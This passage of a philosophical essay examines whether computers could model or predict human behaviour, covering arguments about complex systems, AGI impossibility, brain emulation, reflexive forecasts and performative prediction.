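It is unclear how far this applies to people. Simon cites evidence that activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, may be chaotic or weakly chaotic in some cases. But most of what Marta does can't be very sensitive to small disturbances, or she would not avoid the rain year after year.

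Many equations have no exact solution, a difficulty people sometimes confuse with chaos. For example, no general formula made of familiar operations gives the paths of three bodies that attract one another. Yet as Simon points out, NASA has collected samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and knocked another off course. Its engineers approximated the paths well enough by calculating them in small steps.

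### Averages over many people and over one life

The rule above is an easy case because it is *ergodic*, meaning that the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Anyone who watches one run for long enough therefore learns how nearly all of them behave. Landgrebe and Smith's main argument in their latest paper is that people and their surroundings are not ergodic.

They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player tosses a coin repeatedly, and each head multiplies the player's money by 1.5 while each tail multiplies it by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd should grow by 5 per cent a round. If each player starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000. But one head and one tail leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much as before, so a player who gets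 50 of each ends up with about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average, while almost everybody else eventually loses nearly all their money.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that good test results predict a machine learning program's later performance only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the training and test examples. If human life keeps producing new kinds of cases, success on past data does not guarantee success in the future.

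Landgrebe and Smith are right that success is not guaranteed, but a program may still do well. The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since a few lines of code can calculate every player's exact chances after any number of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. The important difference seems to be that we know the rule of the gamble but not the rules of human life. Modelling human behaviour therefore depends on whether any person or program can learn enough about those rules from limited experience.

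Marta has only limited experience too. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can nevertheless respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If they are right, at least one physical system deals with such processes without a mathematical model of them, so they need a separate reason to think no computer could do the same.

### Systems that have to be run

Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. A savings account is reducible, because a formula gives the balance after fifty years directly. The chaotic rule is also reducible, because its value after n steps from a starting value x is sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x). But the factor 2ⁿ magnifies any error in x, so a shortcut does not make a chaotic process predictable.

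The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is played on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Unlike in a chaotic physical system, we can know the starting state exactly. Yet one pattern of only five live cells keeps producing new shapes for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and people discovered this by running it. No shortcut could predict the outcome of every pattern. People can build a universal computer inside the game, so we could use a general shortcut to determine whether any given program ever stops, which no program can do.

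If Marta's brain is irreducible, a model of her would have to go through about as many steps as her brain does, but it might take less time. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a processor carries out billions of operations a second. With enough processors, a computer might finish simulating Marta's Thursday before Thursday began, although it would also need to know what would happen to her that day.

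Simon uses the Game of Life to answer an argument in the 2022 book that programs can model only logic systems, because every program runs on a computer and a computer is a logic system. Simon objects that this confuses the machine with what the model is about. A weather service's computers behave in an orderly way, but the model running on them is still a model of the weather. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith could define an adequate model as one that predicts a system without running it in full. Complex systems might then have no adequate models, but some of those systems could themselves be programs.

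Landgrebe and Smith answer that the Game of Life only produces output resembling that of a complex system, and is not one itself. They may be right, but a complete model of Marta has to match only her behaviour, so the computer running it need not be a complex system.

### Coping, and copying one brain

Simon also reconstructs two longer arguments that the brain is not a computer. He calls the first one the coping argument:

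1. Nobody can adequately model some of the complex systems around us on a computer.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we can cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
4. Therefore our brains are not computers.

He grants the first premise for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means dealing with the weather, the stock market and other people as well as we could with accurate models of them, we don't cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters sometimes elect con men. If "cope" only means getting by like this, the second premise is true but the third is false, because a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

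In a 2024 reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the coping argument fails but said they had never made it. They object, among other things, that the argument gives people a niche in nature, like other animals, when human intelligence can turn to any subject. They still maintain that people evolved to cope with constantly changing surroundings, and that no machine will ever look after small children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply. But because they reject the coping argument, they can't use our success at such tasks to show that the brain does something no computer could do.

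The second reconstruction, the emulation argument, has the same first premise. Its second premise is that our brains are among the systems nobody can adequately model. These premises are meant to show that nobody can emulate a brain closely enough, and therefore that our brains are not computers. Simon replies that a model of him could fail at the token level, by sometimes choosing differently from him, and still be intelligent in the way people are.

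His analogy is the SP-1200, a drum machine popular with hip-hop producers in the late 1980s. It places beats on a fairly coarse grid, so it cannot reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing, yet the records made with it are plainly music. Anyone who thinks a brain-like program would not be intelligent has to show that what it leaves out is essential to intelligence, and the brain's complexity alone is not enough to show this.

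### Impossible, or beyond present mathematics

Premise B2 is that nobody can model a complex system. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes a weaker claim, that no known mathematical method can do it, from a stronger one, that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, and they say they mean mathematical impossibility, such as the impossibility of a program that determines whether any given program stops. But Turing proved that result by assuming that such a program exists and deriving a contradiction. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, finds no proof of this kind in their book, which examines existing methods one by one and explains why each falls short.

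Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI with a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weak, since a perpetual motion machine would break a known law of physics and an AGI would not. They also say AGI would require a greater mathematical advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance will come. Rapaport objects that people before calculus could not have imagined it either, and that two great physicists may be wrong about the future of mathematics.

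He also notices that the book describes complex systems as systems that nobody can model well enough for reliable engineering. If this is a definition, B2 is automatically true, but B3, that the brain is a complex system, then assumes the argument's conclusion that nobody can model the brain. If the seven marks define a complex system instead, B3 is plausible, but B2 needs the proof that Rapaport could not find.

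Rapaport's other main objection is that an AGI would not need a perfect model. When discussing self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Rapaport also asks what turbulence, the book's standard example of a process that can't be calculated, has to do with thinking.

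In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith denied that perfection plays any part in their argument. They argued that we cannot model, at any level of accuracy, even the intelligence a parrot uses to solve an unfamiliar problem without trial and error. Their reason was that human mathematics can describe only regularities, and complex systems behave irregularly. They also said that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of turbulence.

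The general reason would also rule out calculating the pressure of a gas. Individual molecules in a gas move very irregularly, yet physicists calculate its pressure to several decimal places because the irregular motions have regular averages. We can find out whether human behaviour is regular enough for a given purpose only by trying to predict it. The claim about blood is also doubtful. In the smallest vessels, where oxygen passes into the brain, blood flows slowly and smoothly. Even where the flow is turbulent, someone would have to show that the individual eddies affect what a person thinks.

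### Machines that do not copy the brain

Besides premises B1 to B4, the conclusion depends on A2, that only an emulation of the brain could be generally intelligent. Under Landgrebe and Smith's own definition, a machine would count as an AGI if it coped with the world's problems about as well as people do, however it worked internally. Rapaport recalls the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people have learned to fly without understanding feathers.

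Large language models are a test of A2, because their makers did not build them by emulating a brain. The first edition of the book came out in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT. The second edition leaves the core argument unchanged and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. It also applies the argument to language models, which Landgrebe and Smith regard as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. In their view, a program that only continues texts in likely ways is still a narrow AI, however many subjects it covers.

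Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that the kind of behaviour found in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can emulate it, and that without it there can be no AGI. They have since added that after a few turns there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so nobody could collect a representative sample to train on. But there are also more possible games of Go than anyone could collect, and programs play Go better than any human. A program that learns patterns common to many cases doesn't need to be trained on every case.

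Language models have since become quite good at conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed the model GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a chatbot can keep up a conversation that meets people's deeper psychological needs, but the result shows that a program can imitate short human conversations without anyone having a mathematical theory of them. Smith now lists producing and interpreting language among the few intellectual tasks that narrow AI has mastered. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 book's claim, quoted by Rapaport, that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient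 for AGI.

The second edition puts more weight on practical knowledge, or *knowing how*, the kind of skill Dreyfus had stressed, which has no stated rules. Smith cites a list of tasks from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had offered to bet a million dollars that no AI would manage them by the end of 2025. They include driving in an unfamiliar place, riding a mountain bike along forest trails and babysitting in a strange house. According to Smith, a machine could do such things only if it could predict complex systems, which he considers impossible.

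Driving is a useful test of this, because a busy street contains many people, each of them a complex system. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In an analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles published in 2025, the company's own researchers found far fewer crashes causing injury than they would expect from human drivers on the same kinds of roads. The taxis keep to areas that Waymo has mapped in advance, so they have not passed Marcus's test, but they get through traffic every day without a model that predicts exactly what each pedestrian will do.

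Landgrebe and Smith respond to the progress of language models by questioning the tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best models scored about 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorisation raises scores, but many of the flaws were tests that rejected correct programs, which lowers them. The leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to resist memorisation, when it came out in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI reported 56.8 per cent on the public part of that set for GPT-5.3-Codex.

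Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests are no evidence that AGI is impossible, and that language models are very effective at programming if people check the results carefully. But they predict that machines will fail when given sequences of words that were absent from their training material. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The training material does contain the methods these problems require, so a defender of the prediction could say that the models only recombined them, though most human medallists also win by recombining methods they have learned.

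The success of these systems counts against A2 even if none of them is an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith expected every approach to stop short of general intelligence because, they argued, nobody can model complex systems. The same argument implies that machines cannot converse or drive through traffic, but they now do both to a considerable extent. A2 might still be true, but its defenders would need a new argument.

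### Whether anyone could learn the program from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a separate argument against human-like AI, based on the theory of how long computations take. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, but claim to prove that finding the right program by training on examples of human behaviour would take far too long.

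In one thought experiment, an engineer has the best learning method anyone could invent and a perfect source of data. Whenever she asks, the source gives her a situation and something a person might do in it. She must find a program, below a certain size, that behaves as a person might in new situations. The program only has to do noticeably better than choosing its behaviour at random.

Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if the time doubles with each additional bit of information about the situation, 300 more bits make the problem take about 10⁹⁰ times as long. A faster computer helps little with such growth.

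The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here starts with a source of data and a guarantee that either some short program fits the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which. Computer scientists had already shown that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check given the right evidence. If the engineer had a fast learning method, she could run it on the data and test the resulting program on new examples. She would know that a perfect short program existed if the result did better than chance, and that none existed if it did not. This would give her a fast method for every problem in NP. Almost all experts believe that no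 such method exists, so they conclude that she cannot have a fast learning method either.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires a learner that succeeds on every possible source of data, including artificial ones that resemble a secret code. An engineer who wants human-like behaviour needs a learner that succeeds on only one source, human beings, whose behaviour may have patterns that make it easier to learn. Similarly, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but delivery companies still plan good routes.

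Guerzhoy argues that to repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the artificial cases. They would also have to account for the fact that every real learning method is biased towards some patterns over others, and that this bias may suit human behaviour. Nobody has done this. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every conceivable source of data, but leaves open whether one can learn from people.

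### Copies of a worm, a fly and a piece of mouse

Engineers who want to emulate a particular brain could try to copy its mechanism rather than find its program by mathematics or training. They would need to know which nerve cells connect to which, how strong each connection is, and how the cells respond to signals. Biologists have made much more progress on the first of these than on the other two.

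The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Such a map does not show how strong a connection is, and it does not always show whether the connection excites or quiets the next cell. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's nerve cells one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because nerve cells also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through the mapped connections.

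In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a simulation that connects 136 of the worm's nerve cells to a body in fluid. The simulated worm wriggles towards food in a zigzag, much as real worms do. But nobody had measured the strengths of all the connections, so the researchers had to adjust them until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulation also leaves out most of what a worm can do, such as mating, laying eggs or learning to avoid a harmful smell.

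In October 2024, a large collaboration called FlyWire published the wiring of a complete adult fruit fly brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model in which every cell follows the same rule, adding up incoming signals and firing when the total reaches a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting cells, activity spread to the cells that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They then tested in living flies many of the model's predictions about which cells take part in feeding, and most were correct. The wiring alone reveals a surprising amount, but the model leaves out hunger, learning and most of the brain's chemical signals, so it cannot show why a fly that has just eaten ignores the sugar.

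In March 2026 Eon Systems presented a simulated fly whose body walks, grooms and feeds under the control of a brain model of this type. The company says it linked a small number of the brain's output cells to existing programs that move the legs. The brain model therefore helps select what the fly does, but those programs produce the details of its walk.

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain at this level of detail. The largest piece so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of the brain, which the MICrONS project published in April 2025. The researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 nerve cells while the mouse watched video clips, then cut the tissue into thin slices and traced some 500 million connections. They also trained an artificial network on recordings of this kind, and it predicted how the cells would respond to new videos, including some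 unlike those in its training. The network did not use the wiring map, so it is a simulation of these cells and not an emulation. The recordings track slow changes in calcium inside the cells and miss the exact timing of individual signals. The project also did not measure how connections change when a mouse learns.

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million nerve cells and 26 billion connections. They built it from data on typical cells and typical connections between regions, so it represents a typical mouse cortex, not that of any particular mouse. It produces patterns of electrical activity, but it has no body and no behaviour to compare with a mouse's.

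Landgrebe and Smith can fairly point out that nobody can emulate a worm accurately, forty years after biologists mapped the worm's wiring. The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and researchers can map a brain's fine wiring only after death. But biologists can already measure the strength of a connection or the effect of a chemical signal in a few cells at a time. They have no way to do this for all the cells in one brain, though no known law of physics or mathematics prevents it.

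## Predictions that people learn of, and ideas nobody has had yet

Suppose engineers did manage to emulate Marta's brain accurately. On Wednesday evening they run the emulation, see that she will take the bus on Thursday, and tell her so. Marta doesn't like strangers telling her what she will do, so she cycles. The engineers try again and include their announcement in the emulation, which now shows her cycling. But if they tell her that she will cycle, she will take the bus.

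A *reflexive prediction* is one that can change the behaviour it predicts, because people learn of it or because somebody treats them according to it. People can deliberately alter a predicted future only if they have heard the prediction. If the engineers had written "bus" on paper and locked it in a drawer, Marta would have taken the bus and they would have been right. Some writers conclude from reflexive predictions that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. IAI's *The Storm and the Butterfly*, a philosophy magazine article, gives a popular version of the argument, that nobody can predict the human future because people would deliberately alter it, but this doesn't apply to predictions they never hear.

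### Working out a secret prediction

The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that secrecy is not always enough. He calls people *contrapredictive* if surprising the predictor matters more to them than any difference between the options themselves. Poker players and generals are often in this position. Such a person can always toss a coin. But Scriven thinks that Marta has a better method if she knows what the predictor knows about her:

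1. The predictor has some information about Marta and will predict whatever choice follows from it.
2. Marta has the same information, and can work out what follows from it before she has to choose.
3. Above all, she wants to do something other than what the predictor expects.
4. So if the information implied that she would take the bus, she would work this out and cycle, and the other way round.
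5. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

A prediction kept secret is still a prediction, but here the predictor has none to keep secret. The argument doesn't depend on a soul or on Aaronson's uncopyable quantum states, and Scriven points out that a programmer could easily make a computer contrapredictive. He accepts that something causes Marta's choice and that we might explain it exactly afterwards. But he denies that determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, makes everything predictable.

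An experiment that Scriven describes performing on himself suggests that Marta could do the opposite of what was predicted even if the predictor knew everything about her. Somebody guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns it the other way. Each random guess has an even chance of matching the one that an all-knowing psychologist would have made. After ten rounds, the chance that none of them matched is one in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that the psychologist would have made.

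In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson point out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that both Marta and the predictor can finish their calculations. To predict Marta, the predictor has to work through her reasoning, which includes her attempt to work through the predictor's. Marta has the same problem in reverse, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can finish. If Marta can do far more calculation than the predictor, she will reproduce the prediction and defy it, or find that the predictor has had to guess. If the predictor can do far more, it will finish while she is still calculating, and its prediction will be correct.

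So for any predictor there could be somebody who escapes it, but it doesn't follow that anybody could escape every predictor, because for any person there could also be a predictor who succeeds. Scriven could let Marta put off her choice until she has finished calculating, however long that takes. But the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and unless both can finish, neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

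Their reply seems right for secret predictions, and it makes Scriven's argument a poor defence against machines, because Marta would have to reproduce the calculations of a much faster computer. She could still toss a coin, but a complete model would only have to get the odds right.

### Predictions that somebody announces

Greater speed does not help a predictor that has to announce its prediction. *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, by the philosopher Chris Dorst, describes a device with a red light and a green light. The device receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, and turns on the other. Even a being that knew all the laws of nature and the position of every particle could not give the device a correct prediction. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

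Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to an equation. A predictor must write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time, and somebody who sees the number then chooses 0 or 1. A correct prediction P must equal the action A, but the person always chooses the opposite, so A = not-P. The predictor therefore has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. More computing power doesn't help, because Marta only has to read the prediction and reverse it.

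Rummens and Cuypers argue that this does not threaten determinism. An observer outside the universe could correctly predict that the predictor will write 0 and that Marta will then choose 1, because the observer's prediction could not affect her. An engineer in the next room could do the same if she kept quiet. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, grants that even the predictor may have the correct answer in its memory, but it cannot reveal that answer without making it false.

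The same is true of a complete model of Marta. She might hear a forecast of her own behaviour, so the model has to include what she would do after each possible forecast. If she always does the opposite, this part of the model is very simple. No forecast announced to Dorst's device can be correct, yet one line of code models the device completely. The paradox therefore limits what a predictor can truthfully tell people, not how well it can model them.

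It also limits how the predictor can use a secret prediction. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a man's driving record and refuses to insure his car. The man realises that the agent expects another accident, so he may drive more carefully. Anyone who acts on a prediction risks revealing it. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with secret information to save it for when a lot is at stake.

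### Forecasts that come true after publication

Pollsters and economists have to publish their forecasts, and people may react to them. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the social scientist Herbert Simon, in a separate paper on elections, asked whether a published forecast could still be correct after people had reacted to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their common result. Let R(P) be what happens if the forecaster publishes P. Suppose that R is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result, and that the quantities involved have upper and lower limits. Then there is some forecast for which R(P) = P, which means it comes true after people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*.

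Suppose that 48 per cent of voters would support a candidate if there were no poll. Some of them like to back a winner, so publishing a poll shifts her support by 0.3 of the distance between the published figure and 50 per cent. If the pollster publishes 48, which is two points below 50, her support drops by 0.6 to 47.4, and the poll is wrong. To be right, the pollster needs

P = 48 + 0.3(P − 50).

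This gives 0.7P = 33, so P is about 47.1. If the pollster publishes 47.1, the candidate gets 47.1 per cent.

Such a figure must exist if the result changes without jumps as the published forecast rises from 0 to 100. The result cannot be below 0 or above 100, so it is at least as high as a forecast of 0 and no higher than a forecast of 100. At some forecast in that range, the two must therefore be equal. The papers of 1954 relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once.

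Suppose a contrarian walker at a fork in the road goes left if the published probability of his going left is below 50 per cent, and right otherwise. If the forecaster publishes 30 per cent, he is certain to go left, so the correct figure was 100, while a forecast of 50 per cent or more makes him certain to go right, so the correct figure was 0. No published number can be right, because the true probability drops from 100 per cent to 0 when the published one reaches 50.

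If the walker is less decisive, a correct forecast exists again. Suppose his chance of going left falls steadily from 100 per cent to 0 as the published figure rises from 49 to 51. If the forecaster publishes 50, the walker's chance of going left is 50 per cent, so the forecast is correct, but it is no more informative than the same forecast for a coin toss. When the walker's chance of going left changes continuously with the published figure, some forecast must be correct, but it may not be of much use.

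The physicist John Barrow objected in a letter, *In short* (1998), that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to choices, because they are discrete. The objection matters for a single walker or a small committee. But if ten million people vote, one vote changes the result by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, so the steps are negligible in a poll reported to one decimal place.

A large crowd's behaviour can still change abruptly if many people react to the same thing. Scriven raised this objection against Simon. Suppose that 54 per cent of the electorate would vote for a candidate, but ten per cent will desert her if a poll shows her winning. She gets 44 per cent if the poll puts her above 50, and 54 per cent otherwise, so no poll can predict her share correctly. If only three per cent would desert her, a poll of 51 would be correct. Scriven thought jumps at 50 per cent quite likely,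 because that is where the forecast winner changes.

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may never find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that researchers still disagree about whether early leaders usually gain further support or lose some to the underdog. If voters in our example favoured the underdog just as strongly, the correct figure would be about 48.5 instead of 47.1. For markets, Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

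There may also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, while customers who empty their accounts because they expect a bank run are trackers. If all the customers are trackers and fully believe the forecaster, they will empty their accounts when a run is forecast and leave their money in the bank when it isn't. Either forecast would be correct, and the forecaster's choice between them more or less decides what happens.

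### Policies and labels that people react to

People who never hear a model's prediction may still react to a policy based on it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the large economic models that governments used to compare policies. The equations in these models described how people had behaved under past policies, but a new policy may change what people expect and therefore how they behave. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

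Suppose a government unexpectedly offers firms a tax credit on new machinery during a recession, and firms buy more machines. An economist measures the effect and recommends a credit in every recession. Once firms expect the credit, they will put off buying machines whenever a recession seems likely, and the policy may make the recession worse. The economist measured the effect correctly, but it depended on firms not expecting the credit.

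Lucas still thought economists should model people. He wanted them to model what people want and what they can do, and to work out from this how they would respond to each policy. In our earlier terms, he was asking for explanations. This is difficult. The economists Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer later found that some models of the kind Lucas recommended held up less well across changes in policy than older ones.

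The philosopher Ian Hacking described a similar effect in psychiatry and the social sciences, which he called *looping effects*. Unlike an electron, a person may behave differently because of how they are classified, for example after a doctor gives them a diagnosis. His best-known example is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it after some sensational cases. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms that doctors and the public had come to expect. According to Hacking, patients at first had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was seventeen. A type-level model of these patients that was accurate in 1970 would soon have been wrong, even though nobody made a mistake collecting the data.

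### Retraining a model on people it has affected

Engineers can respond by collecting new data and retraining the model, but the new data come from people who have already been subject to the old model's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when engineers keep doing this. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely even if the customer never sees the prediction.

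They call a model *performatively stable* if, once it is in use, no other model would predict the resulting data better. Such a model is the machine learning counterpart of the poll that comes true. If engineers retrain it on those data, they get the same model back.

Their simplest example is a biased coin, which we can adapt to an app that tells each commuter in a group how likely they are to take the bus. Without the app, 70 per cent of the group would take it. Each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 raises the true figure by 0.2 points, so if the app gives 70 per cent, 74 per cent take the bus. The engineers retrain it to give 74, and the figure rises to 74.8. Retraining it again raises the figure to 74.96. With further retraining, the figure approaches 75, the stable forecast, at which the app's prediction matches what commuters do after seeing it.

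Retraining works here because each round leaves only a fifth of the previous error. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version with three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's adjustable numbers.
- γ is the least that the model's error curves upwards around its best setting. The larger it is, the more clearly the data favour one setting over its neighbours.
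- β limits how strongly a change in the data or the settings can alter the slope of the error.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if γ is above zero and εβ/γ is below 1, which means that people must not react too strongly to changes in the model. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that even when retraining converges, it never exactly reaches the stable model, so in practice engineers stop once the changes are small enough.

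Later work relaxed these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without the upward-curving error, given different assumptions about how people respond. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the limit on how strongly people react can also be looser if the model causes only part of the change in their behaviour, but the stable model then keeps changing as the rest of the world does.

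The contrarian walker is still a problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a case just like his, in which the outcome is 1 when the model predicts 0 and 0 when it predicts 1, so retraining makes the predictions alternate forever. Outcomes can also change abruptly with the prediction in practice, because institutions often act on cut-offs. In Wisconsin, pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls just below a cut-off are much more likely to graduate than pupils just above it, because schools often give extra help to those below.

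Farina and Perdomo show that stability is possible even here if the forecaster can switch at random between several models. The forecaster could switch between figures slightly below and slightly above one half. The walker would then go left about half the time, and no single figure would have fit his choices better. The forecasts would be right on average, but each one would still favour the direction he didn't take.

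A stable model can still be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the only stable model has the largest error of all available models. In the commuter app, the stable forecast of 75 per cent has an average squared error of 0.188. If the app instead forecasts 83 per cent, only about 77 per cent take the bus, so the forecast is false, but the error falls to 0.183. This is because the higher forecast moves each commuter's chance of taking the bus further from 50 per cent, which makes the choice easier to predict. An engineer who cared only about this error would therefore choose the false forecast.

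This gives some mathematical support to a claim by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. In *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, she argues that people are inherently unpredictable, but systems that sort them and predict their behaviour "impose order, equilibrium, and stability" on that behaviour. She thinks the predictions are wrong and that imposing this order harms people, especially those at the margins of society. The app shows only that a predictor can make people more predictable, not how often this happens.

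But if Birhane is right, people's freedom to defy predictions protects them less than Scriven's argument suggests. Marta can defy a forecast only if she has another option. If every lender uses the same model and it rates her a bad risk, she will not get a loan, however unpredictable she might have been as a borrower.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave an argument against predicting human affairs that does not depend on anybody reacting to a forecast. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasons roughly as follows:

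1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise rests on the idea that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Popper also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can calculate its own results in advance, and that the same is true of a society of predictors.

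In 1950 Popper had tried to support this with Gödel's theorem. He argued that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers object that somebody could build the computer to answer every mathematical question with an error message, which would make its replies easy to predict. This objection does not affect Popper's simpler point, because a machine that reached a result early enough to predict it would already have the result.

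Popper did not think his argument ruled out all social prediction. Economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. We can also predict that somebody will have an idea without knowing what it is, as when an investor bets that one of twenty laboratories will find a better battery. And most of what Marta does on an ordinary Thursday doesn't depend on new ideas.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre lists four sources of unpredictability in human affairs, beginning with Popper's:

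- *New concepts.* Suppose that somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, they describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and have thereby invented it.
- *Decisions not yet made.* If Marta has not decided whether to take a job abroad, she cannot predict what she will do, or anything that depends on it.
- *The game-like side of social life.* People try to predict one another while hiding their own intentions, and they know that others are doing the same.
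- *Accidents.* William III died after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

MacIntyre also stresses how much of life is predictable, because people keep to timetables and there are regularities in both nature and society.

Marta's undecided choices mainly limit her own predictions. MacIntyre grants that an observer may be able to predict her decision, but adds that the observer cannot foresee how their own undecided choices will affect her. A predictor avoids this difficulty if its actions are already settled or if it leaves her alone.

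Situations that resemble games favour whoever can calculate more, as Lewis and Richardson's reply suggests. A player may not need to predict the others. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker, mainly by calculating a strategy that was hard for any opponent to exploit rather than by predicting what each of them would do.

Accidents limit what anyone can predict without the relevant facts. Someone who knew about the molehill might have foreseen the fall, but some small causes always remain unknown, and a predictor can then at best give correct probabilities.

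People who count on innovation to protect them from machines usually have in mind the difficulty of predicting new concepts, which limits only those who have not yet thought of them. Charles Darwin had worked out the theory of natural selection by the early 1840s but had not published it. In 1856 the geologist Charles Lyell urged him to publish before somebody else did. They could foresee that another naturalist might reach the same theory because Darwin already had it, and in 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay that set it out. Darwin and Lyell belonged to the same society as Wallace, so even an insider can sometimes predict an idea.

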